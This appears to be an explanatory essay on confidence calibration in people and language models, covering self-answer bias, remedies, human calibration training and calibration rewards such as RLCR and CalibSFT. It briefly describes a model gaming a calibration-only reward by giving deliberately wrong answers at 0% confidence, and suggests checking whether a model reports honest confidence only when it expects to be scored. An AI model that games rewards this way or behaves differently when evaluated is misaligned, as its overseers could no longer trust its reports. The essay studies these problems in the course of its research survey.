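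The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice was blank.

The researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, first rescaled to match accuracy, so the effect isn't confined to the percentages that models write. They compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence given by Bayes' rule. The table shows the difference in percentage points, and a positive number means too much confidence.

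| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.1 | 21.0 |
| Agrees | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | 8.6 |

Seeing its own answer gave the model no new information about the city, yet its confidence ended up 21 points too high. Disagreement lowered its confidence too much. Suppose the model is 80% confident and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7, which is a confidence of 63%. With the first answer hidden, the model's average reaction to disagreement was 2.6 times as large as Bayes' rule warranted. In this example, a reaction that large would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers. The model gave agreement roughly the right weight.

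The model even followed advice that was no better than chance. When a source with 50% accuracy on two-option questions disagreed with the model's first answer, and the model could not see that answer, it switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested two possible explanations for the model's attachment to a visible answer. The first was that the model was just copying the answer. They planted a wrong first answer to an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was still processing the question. The second was that text in the conversation outweighed knowledge stored in the model's weights. To test this, they invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt, so that the earlier answer and the facts needed to check it were both in the conversation. The effect was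 about as large as before.

Finally, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and the model changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. This is the reverse of how the model should weigh evidence, because another model's answer is new information, while its own mostly repeats what it could work out again.

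### Which explanation fits

Four explanations are worth comparing.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Something like self-defense | Extra confidence in its own answer, and resistance to criticism | Models gave disagreement too much weight |
| Consistency with text in the conversation | Extra confidence in any visible answer, whoever gave it | The effect disappeared when another model got the credit |
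| Deference to the user | Extra confidence in the user's answer | Models were less confident in the user's answer |
| A learned assistant role | Extra confidence in whatever the assistant has said, and a readiness to back down when corrected | None in these experiments, but none tested it directly |

Deference could still explain why models give in to criticism, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have encouraged it. But a model that was only being deferential should overreact to agreement too, and Gemma barely did.

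Consistency is a better explanation in a narrower form, favored by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, where the model is consistent with its own earlier answer in particular. They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident, since otherwise it would have given a different one. For a person, this can be a sensible inference. If you find an old exam in your handwriting and can't remember the subject, the fact that you ticked B is some reason to think B is right. The inference fails if an experimenter ticked B for you.

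People do something similar when vanity seems to have little to do with it. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose which of two ways a field of dots was moving, then estimated the exact direction. The estimates were strongly biased toward the choice they had just made. One explanation is that people commit to a choice and stop keeping track of the alternatives, which saves effort but makes them somewhat less accurate.

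*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) further supports the consistency account. Models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing of any later task. They then saw their answers again and decided whether to show each one to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median gap in AUROC was 0.13 when the models rated their confidence in words and 0.20 when they used numbers, but only 0.02 for token probabilities.

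This gap could arise simply because models withhold low-confidence answers. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence explained by token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it barely predicted whether the answer was right. If stated confidence partly expresses commitment, it makes sense that it rises when an answer is labeled as the assistant's, because the label bears on commitment but provides no information about geography.

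A learned role could produce that commitment. In example dialogues, the assistant's answers are presumably mostly right, and an assistant who is corrected usually thanks the user and gives way. A model trained on such dialogues might learn both to treat its own answers as right and to give way when corrected. This explanation fits everything above, but that is weak evidence for it, because a learned role could explain almost any behavior found in chats. Researchers could test it by repeating the label experiment on base, dialogue-tuned and preference-tuned versions of one model. If the effect were absent in the base model and appeared after training on example dialogues, a learned role would be a much more likely explanation.

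A model can show this attachment to its own answers without having a lasting self-image. Confidence changes as soon as the label does, and models treat planted answers as their own although they never chose them, so the attachment depends on whose answer it appears to be in the current conversation. This doesn't rule out a motive, since a vain person would also stop defending an answer if you convinced her it was a colleague's. The stronger evidence against self-defense is how easily the models gave way. Someone protecting her pride should discount criticism, but Gemma gave it extra weight.

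### How a second look helps people

A second look alone does little to improve people's calibration. In Buratti and Allwood's *Improved realism of confidence for an episodic memory event*, participants answered questions about a video clip, rated their confidence, and then went back to change any ratings that seemed wrong. Their calibration improved only slightly. The better-known remedies give people something specific to look for.

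**Considering the opposite** means asking how things would look if your view were wrong. Someone who finds a study convincing might ask whether she would have trusted the same methods had the result gone the other way. Lord, Preston and Lepper tested this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984) with two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted participants either with explicit instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both kinds of prompt reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

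If people were biased because they didn't care enough about fairness, an appeal to fairness should have worked at least as well. Lord and colleagues conclude that people are biased because they fail to think of possibilities that conflict with what they believe. But the study measured bias in judgment, not the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer give a similar explanation for anchoring, in which an estimate drifts toward a number that someone has just suggested. They think the number brings to mind facts that fit it. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it, because listing them brought other facts to mind.

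**Asking what is missing** addresses a different problem, which is that someone can weigh the evidence she has fairly and still forget how much she lacks. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) compared this remedy with considering the alternative in *Known Unknowns*. They gave 254 participants eight questions with four options each, such as which of four cars has the largest engine. One group wrote two reasons in favor of an option they had rejected. Another listed two things they didn't know that would help them answer, such as whether one of the cars was a sedan or an SUV.

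| Group | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Reasons for another option | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Missing information | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

The two prompts worked differently. Arguing for another option left confidence unchanged but raised accuracy, probably because some people persuaded themselves of the right answer. Accuracy rose similarly, from 62.9% to 69.7%, in a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Listing missing information lowered confidence. That group was also somewhat more accurate, which accounts for nearly half of its improvement, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

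Hard questions like these can produce overconfidence through noise alone, so in another experiment Walters and colleagues drew questions at random from a large database. The 250 participants answered ten questions without a prompt and ten with one. Listing missing information cut overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, while considering the alternative cut it from 4.5 to 3.4, which was not a significant change.

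The missing-information prompt also seemed to work where people needed it. On topics where they were normally overconfident, it reduced their overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On topics where they were well calibrated or underconfident, it had no significant effect. This selectivity would make it more useful than a remedy that lowers confidence on every topic, but the evidence for it falls just short of statistical significance. In both experiments, the prompt's advantage over considering the alternative was too small to be sure of.

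Walters and colleagues also say the prompt should fail when people don't know the relevant facts. An analyst judging whether a country has nuclear weapons may know that enriched uranium matters but not think of it until someone asks what she is missing. A novice who has never heard of enriched uranium can't list it even when asked.

Taking the outside view means setting aside the details of a case and asking how similar cases turned out. This can help account for problems that nobody can list in advance. Suppose a student expects to finish an essay in four days, although her last five took a week each. She may not be able to say what will delay this one, but her record already includes the effects of delays she didn't foresee. The investors who looked up their past trades used this kind of information, and they became less overconfident about beating the market. The method needs a record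 of comparable cases, which a one-off question about Rome doesn't obviously have, although a person's record on other latitude questions would do.

### The same remedies in models

Based on their finding, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This requires no retraining and works on models whose internals are closed. The nearest equivalent for people is to review their own work as though a colleague had written it, but they have to imagine the other author, while a model only needs the answer to be labeled as someone else's, even if the label is false.

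Prasad and Nguyen used a version of the outside view in their debates when they told models that the chance of beating a copy of themselves was exactly 50%. The average opening bet fell from 64.1 to 50.0, and no debate ended with both sides at 75 or more. Some models may only have repeated the figure, since every opening bet by OpenAI's o3-mini was exactly 50. The base rate corrected the opening bets, but the average still rose to 57.1 by the end of the debates.

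Another remedy is to ask the model for its confidence before it answers. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that this reduced overconfidence, mostly on hard questions. The attachment effects above may be one reason, since a separate request for confidence contains no answer labeled as the assistant's. But the resulting estimate is of how often the model gets such questions right in general, so a reader can't use it to decide which answer in a batch to check.

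There is less evidence on whether models benefit from listing reasons for doubt. Reasoning models, which may raise objections to their own answers as they work, did better than chat models on LifeEval, but the two kinds of model differ in too many other ways to attribute the improvement to that habit. The debate results are discouraging, because models became more confident even though they had to quote and answer their opponents' claims. The task may explain this, since a debater reads the other side's case in order to rebut it, while someone considering the opposite has to come up with that case herself.

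Gemma's overreaction to disagreement suggests that a list of objections could also make a model much less confident than it should be, especially if the objections seem to come from someone else. A test of this remedy should therefore include many questions the model gets right and check whether its confidence falls less on those than on the ones it gets wrong.

### When the second look repeats the mistake

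A common way to check a model is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested this method in September on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 99 trivia questions, stated its confidence, and then answered each question three more times.

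| Measure of confidence | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Stated in a second request about the same answer | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement among three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

DeepSeek repeated its mistake in all three new answers for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight. These numbers are small, though the pattern is easy to explain. Repeating a question can reveal that a model is guessing at random, but not that it has learned something false. A model that takes Rome's warm climate as proof that it lies farther south than New York will probably name New York as the more northern city every time.

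Asking a model again for its confidence in a fixed answer didn't reliably help either. DeepSeek's first confidence figures were close to calibrated, with an ECE of 0.03. On the second look, its average confidence was 78% although 91% of its answers were right, and its ECE rose to 0.13. Meyer and colleagues also reworded the second request, in one version asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The rewordings changed confidence by 4 to 8 points on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. Anyone comparing two second-look methods needs to show a larger difference than these rewordings produced.

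The human remedies have the same limit. Someone relying on an outdated textbook can consider the opposite of her answer and still find no reason to doubt it.

These remedies can work even when the cause of overconfidence isn't motivational. Arguing against a suggested number helps experts whose only problem is that the wrong facts come to mind. Walters and colleagues offered participants up to $212 for good performance, but those who weren't asked what information they were missing were still 23.5 points overconfident, so the question reduced overconfidence that the money had not removed. The remedy depends on the judge having relevant knowledge that she hasn't used. A motive could make it less effective, since someone who badly wants to be right may think of only weak objections. So when a new label or a request for objections lowers a model's confidence, that isn't evidence that the model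 is vain.

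## Calibration training in people and calibration rewards in models

Calibration training shows people how often they are right when they state a given level of confidence. Someone relying on an outdated textbook might learn that only 75 of the 100 answers she gave with 95% confidence were right. She can then start saying 75%, even if she doesn't know which of her facts are out of date. Developers can do something similar for a model by making its reward depend on the confidence it states.

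### How people practice

In a typical calibration training session, people answer a batch of questions, give a probability for each answer, and then get feedback. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, distinguish two kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback consists of the right answers and a total score. Performance feedback compares how often a person was right with the probabilities she gave. For example, she might learn that she said 80% 40 times and was right 24 times, and so say 60% the next time she feels that sure. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and found that calibration feedback improved calibration.

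Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came from the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had similar results. The gains carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

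Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) think the trainees simply learned to adjust the numbers they reported. On this view, people already have some sense of which answers are more likely to be right but translate it badly into percentages, and they can correct the translation after seeing their results once. If the trainees had instead been getting better at telling their good answers from their bad ones, they would probably have kept improving for longer.

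A follow-up supports this. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, tested 15 people they had trained three to twelve months earlier, 12 untrained people, and eight experts who had read the research on overconfidence (the two authors among them). Everyone answered 500 two-option questions, such as which of two cities has more people. The researchers classed a question as easy if the two quantities were far apart and hard if they were close. They then calculated

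sensitivity = (confidence on easy questions − confidence on hard ones) / (accuracy on easy questions − accuracy on hard ones)

| Group | Accuracy | Confidence | Answers given 100% | Share of those that were right | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | 74% | 22.4% | 85% | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | 65% | 9.6% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75% | 68% | 7.7% | 97% | 0.60 |

Months later, the trained group was no longer overconfident and claimed certainty much less often. But its confidence tracked the difficulty of the questions no better than the untrained group's did. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trained group may have been lucky, because the test happened to be about as hard as its training questions.

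Treating a sensitivity of 1.0 as ideal is too strict. The quiz-taker who misjudged the difficulty of one question in four would score only 0.25 even after perfectly correcting her confidence figures, because her confidence would differ by 7.5 points between easy and hard questions while her accuracy differed by 30. A low score can therefore reflect poor information about difficulty rather than a failure to use that information. The experts reached 0.60, but they also knew more of the answers.

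All eight experts were underconfident. They had apparently read that people are overconfident and lowered their figures too far.

### How long the gains last and how far they carry

The largest trials come from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years on 344 questions about events such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive either an hour of training before their first forecast or no training. The training explained how to think in probabilities, warned about overconfidence, and recommended the outside view. It also included a quiz in which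 people rated their confidence and then saw how accurate they had been.

| Condition | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

An hour of training halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the effect did not fade during the forecasting year. The drop in teams was about as large but not statistically significant. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from better accuracy.

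Everyone in the tournament received Brier scores and saw a ranking, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding instruction to scorekeeping. Extra experience seems to have made little difference, since forecasters in their third year were about as well calibrated as those in their first. Similarly, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees stopped improving after one round of feedback.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the project's training for four years and found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The questions were far more varied than those in most laboratory studies, so this is some of the best evidence that training people carries over to new problems. But the course combined several kinds of advice, and we can't tell from the trials which of them worked.

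Weather forecasters get this kind of practice at work, because they soon learn whether it rained. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Moore and colleagues put the average Brier score for next-day rain forecasts at 0.13, close to the 0.14 that tournament forecasters achieved in the last week of a question. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since some events are easier to predict than others. Kelly and Mandel also list experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors as well-calibrated people who get prompt feedback. These people weren't randomly assigned to their occupations, so something other than feedback may have contributed to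 their calibration.

Other results are less encouraging. Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Over three or four hours, the analysts took six tests with feedback and learned two techniques: comparing a bet on their answer with a bet on a spin of a wheel, and assuming an answer was wrong and explaining why. Before the course, they were overconfident when they gave 90% ranges for city populations, but underconfident on true-or-false questions about the same subject. Afterward, their ranges were much better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Their accuracy on those questions fell from 80% to 76%, which alone would have reduced underconfidence, so their confidence must have fallen by more than 4 percentage points.

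The study had no untrained control group. Still, a general drop in confidence would explain both changes, while a better sense of which answers were right would not. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other.

Scores may not help much without instruction. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) tested a form of scored feedback that needs no instructor. They ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, and calibration did not improve.

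### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, apply the same idea to models in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, considers how it might be wrong, and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = z − (c − z)²

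This is the Brier-type reward that did well in the comparison by Tan, Lin and colleagues. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, its expected value is

p − [p(1 − p) + (c − p)²] = p² − (c − p)²

The subtracted term is zero only when the stated confidence equals *p*, and the remaining term, *p*², is larger for answers more likely to be right. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

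Without the first *z*, the reward would depend on calibration alone, and a model could earn a perfect score with a wrong answer. The expected reward would be −p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which reaches its maximum of zero when the model gives an answer that is certain to be right with 100% confidence, or one that is certain to be wrong with 0% confidence. Asked whether Rome or New York is farther north, the model could answer "Sydney" with 0% confidence and receive the maximum reward.

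The choice of calibration penalty also matters, because a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh the single point for a correct answer. The table gives expected rewards for three replies to the question about Rome and New York, assuming the model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right.

| Reply | Calibration alone | RLCR | Correctness with logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
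| Best guess, 60% confidence | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Best guess, 95% confidence | −0.36 | 0.24 | −0.63 |
| "Sydney", 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only RLCR rewards a model most for giving its honest best guess. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that reward calibration alone could lead models, especially larger ones, to give wrong answers on purpose.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from a version of HotpotQA in which some of the supplied documents were missing. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, math and common sense.

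| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved how well the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which most of the methods in earlier sections failed to do.

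In the middle row, the model rewarded only for correct answers has an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE equal to its error rate, which is 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other sets. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have exactly these figures. The base model's figures suggest an average confidence of about 93%, so rewarding correct answers alone seems to have pushed stated confidence up to the maximum, even though the reward didn't depend on it.

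The researchers repeated the experiment with 15,000 math problems. ECE on math was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness-only reward, at almost the same accuracy. On other subjects, ECE was 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 with the correctness-only reward.

RLCR changes the reward and also instructs the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Damani and colleagues tested these two changes separately on HotpotQA. Adding the analysis instructions to the model trained only for correctness reduced its ECE just from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward.

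The model remained somewhat overconfident. The researchers sampled several of its answers to the same question and added up its confidence in each distinct answer. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar question sets, so the model was still giving high confidence to contradictory answers.

### Figures the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. If a model almost never states 30% confidence, training can rarely reinforce that answer, even where it would earn a higher reward. Wang and colleagues (September 2026) examined this problem in three models that developers had already tuned: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Before any calibration training, the models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to math problems, and they stated high confidence in their wrong answers too.

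Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on some kind of question and only ever reports 90% or 30%. By the formula for the Brier score, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 + (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.57 if it says 90%, and 0.21 if it says 30%. Training should clearly favor 30%. But Wang and colleagues prove that the push toward any figure is proportional to how often the model already gives it. If *q* is the share of replies that say 30%, then

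push toward 30% = q × (average penalty − 0.21)

| Share of replies that say 30% | Average penalty | Push toward 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.390 | 0.090 |
| 10% | 0.534 | 0.032 |
| 2% | 0.563 | 0.007 |
| 0.1% | 0.570 | 0.0004 |

A model that outputs a confidence of 90% in 98% of its replies would improve the most by changing, but training pushes it to change only about a thirteenth as strongly as it would if its replies were evenly split between 90% and a lower figure. Random sampling makes this worse. If training samples eight replies to a question, there is an 85% chance that all eight give 90%, which leaves no lower figure to compare them with.

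The push toward 30% never disappears entirely. Each small step makes the model answer 30% slightly more often, which makes the next step larger, so in this example the model would eventually learn to answer 30%. Real training involves many more figures and may stop long before then.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise during training. The model kept using a handful of confidence levels and mostly moved its answers from one level to another, which corrects average confidence without identifying the wrong answers. In the final tests, however, the RLCR model's AUROC averaged 0.82 over eight sets of math problems, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model, so the lack of a rise during training doesn't mean that RLCR never improves discrimination.

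The trained model's confidence still varied only weakly with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its confidence was only 9.7% lower. The ratio of the confidence drop to the accuracy drop is about 0.25, close to the 0.30 that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in people they had trained. In both cases, training lowered average confidence without making it follow difficulty closely. The comparison is loose because the human ratio uses two halves of one test and the model's uses two different tests.

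### Teaching a range of figures first

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, shows the model examples of many different confidence figures before reinforcement learning begins. The model first answers each training question 50 times. The researchers then replace the confidence in each response with

target = ½ × (share of the 50 responses that were right) + ½ × (1 if this response was right, 0 if it was wrong)

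If the model solves a problem 20 times out of 50, the right responses get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The average target is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, which matches the success rate. The model thus learns how hard a question is, while right answers still get higher targets than wrong ones.

Many questions were always or never solved, so 61% of these targets were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore picked an equal number of examples for each target. They also trained the model to imitate the reasoning only from right responses. From wrong responses, it learned only the low target.

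The table shows average results for Qwen3-8B on eight sets of math problems and eight sets of general questions. All the training used math.

| Training | Math, ECE | Math, AUROC | General, ECE | General, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

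The combination did best on every measure, and accuracy was slightly higher than with RLCR alone. CalibSFT also improved the average ECE and AUROC of four other reinforcement learning methods. After the combined training, the correlation between the model's average confidence and its accuracy across sets of questions rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on math and from 0.51 to 0.73 on general questions.

*ConfTuner* scores every confidence figure the model could give, from 0% to 100%, rather than only the one it writes. It weights each figure's Brier penalty by the probability the model gives that figure, then adds up the results, which removes the randomness of sampling. But because of the weighting, each training step still barely changes the probability of a figure that the model is very unlikely to give, so the obstacle in the table above remains. The method nonetheless cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B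 on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.04, which suggests that a poor starting point slows calibration training more than it prevents it.

### Rewarding a model for judging itself

A person can also practice predicting how well calibrated she will be. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, published in June, add a version of this to a model's training. (Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking.)

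The model writes several responses to a question and gives a confidence figure for each sentence. The researchers compare each figure with how consistently the model makes the same claim across its responses. If the two are close for 80% of the sentences in a response, its faithfulness is 0.8. The model also predicts this number, and its self-judgment score is

Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

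For responses with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z, so among good responses, those the model judged accurately count for more. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. They trained on one dataset and tested on ten tasks, and the gains carried over without a loss of accuracy.

Only large errors lower the multiplier much. If the model predicts 0.5 when its faithfulness is 0.8, the multiplier is 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction.

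The reward also mainly measures whether the model's stated confidence matches the consistency of its answers, although a smaller part covers accuracy and ordinary calibration. A model that always says, wrongly, that New York is farther north than Rome is perfectly consistent, so 100% confidence would count as perfectly faithful. The method can correct a model that states more confidence than its consistency supports, but it does little for one that gives the same wrong answer every time.

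RLCR's reward covers the confidence figure but not the wording around it, so a model could write "60%" after three paragraphs of firm assertions. Liu and colleagues address this gap in their second stage, where another model rewrites the response with hedges that match the figures. People preferred these hedges to those of the strongest competing method in 96% of comparisons on average.

### What carries over to new tasks

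The table compares ECE before and after training, on tasks like those used in training and on new ones. The *ConfTuner* models were all trained on HotpotQA, and their "new tasks" are four other question sets.

| Method and model | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| CalibSFT and RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
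| *ConfTuner*, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| *ConfTuner*, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| *ConfTuner*, Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Average calibration on new tasks improved in every case, but usually by much less than on familiar ones. An ECE of about 0.2 after training is still high. Some of the individual results behind these averages showed no improvement. For example, *ConfTuner* left Qwen2.5's ECE on grade-school math unchanged at 0.13.

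These models started out overconfident on most tasks, so simply lowering every confidence estimate would look like successful transfer. Kelly and Mandel detected this problem in people only because their analysts happened to be underconfident on one of the two tasks. For models, AUROC provides a similar check, since lowering every estimate by the same amount leaves it unchanged. RLCR passes this check because it raised AUROC on new tasks from 0.54 to 0.68. CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on general questions, but it fails the check because AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had become less confident without getting better at spotting its mistakes. A harder test would use tasks on which the model starts out underconfident, to see whether training raises its confidence there.

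### Where training a model differs from training a person

An instructor can tell a person to try lower confidence levels and explain why, and the person can start at once. The eight experts lowered theirs just by reading the research. Reward training adjusts a model's parameters to make higher-reward answers more likely, so it can't reinforce a confidence level that the model never writes. CalibSFT makes up for this by supplying examples of the missing levels. Developers might also tell the model during training to use the whole scale, so that the reward can reinforce the levels that were right.

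A person who understands the reason for an adjustment can also see where it doesn't apply. If she knows she was overconfident because the questions were obscure, she needn't become less confident about her own phone number. A reward doesn't require a model to learn the reason. The model's reward would rise in training whether it learned to recognize its weak answers or just learned to give lower percentages for a certain style of question. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees seem to have learned something equally simple, however, so people don't fully use their advantage.

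Models get far more calibration practice than people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's most heavily trained participants judged 2,200 answers, while Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions and sampled several responses to each. The participants made nearly all their improvement in the first 200 judgments, so they needed much less practice than the models but also stopped improving much sooner.

People are sometimes embarrassed by a low score, avoid looking at it, or dwell on a better one, but a model does none of these during this training. Later training can still overwrite what the model learned. When Damani and colleagues gave their math model 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR, it had their best calibration on new subjects, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without that step. They suspect that the model had forgotten some of what it knew.

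### How much to expect under each diagnosis

Calibration rewards should help most when a model has information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. This could happen if the model had copied its percentages from human text, or if raters had trained it to express less uncertainty than it had. Training could then connect its stated confidence to the information it already has, which should improve both ECE and AUROC. The results for RLCR are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because training might also have created new information about accuracy.

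If models are overconfident because grading gives no credit for expressing doubt, RLCR removes the cause directly. The benefit may last only while the reward is in use, since training on correctness alone apparently drove Qwen2.5's stated confidence to 100%. Developers would therefore need to keep scoring confidence in every later round of reinforcement learning.

When a model lacks the relevant knowledge and has no sign of the gap, a calibration reward can teach it only how often it is wrong on questions of that kind. It might learn to state 60% confidence on questions about latitude, which would remove its average overconfidence but not show which answers are wrong. The same limit applies when noise causes the overconfidence.

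If a model is overconfident because an answer appears as its own, RLCR can teach it to correct for this, since the reward scores the confidence figures it gives right after answering. The correction might not suit answers that appear under the user's label, where the extra confidence was smaller. Researchers could check whether a reward-seeking model reports honest figures only when it expects to be scored by comparing its confidence on the same questions in a test and in an ordinary conversation.

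For people, the benefit of calibration training depends on who sees their scores. Private feedback can correct a sincere mistake, but an analyst who exaggerates to impress clients already knows that her figures are too high, so she needs an audience that sees her record. The Good Judgment Project provided one by ranking forecasters on their Brier scores, which meant they gained standing by being well calibrated rather than by sounding certain.
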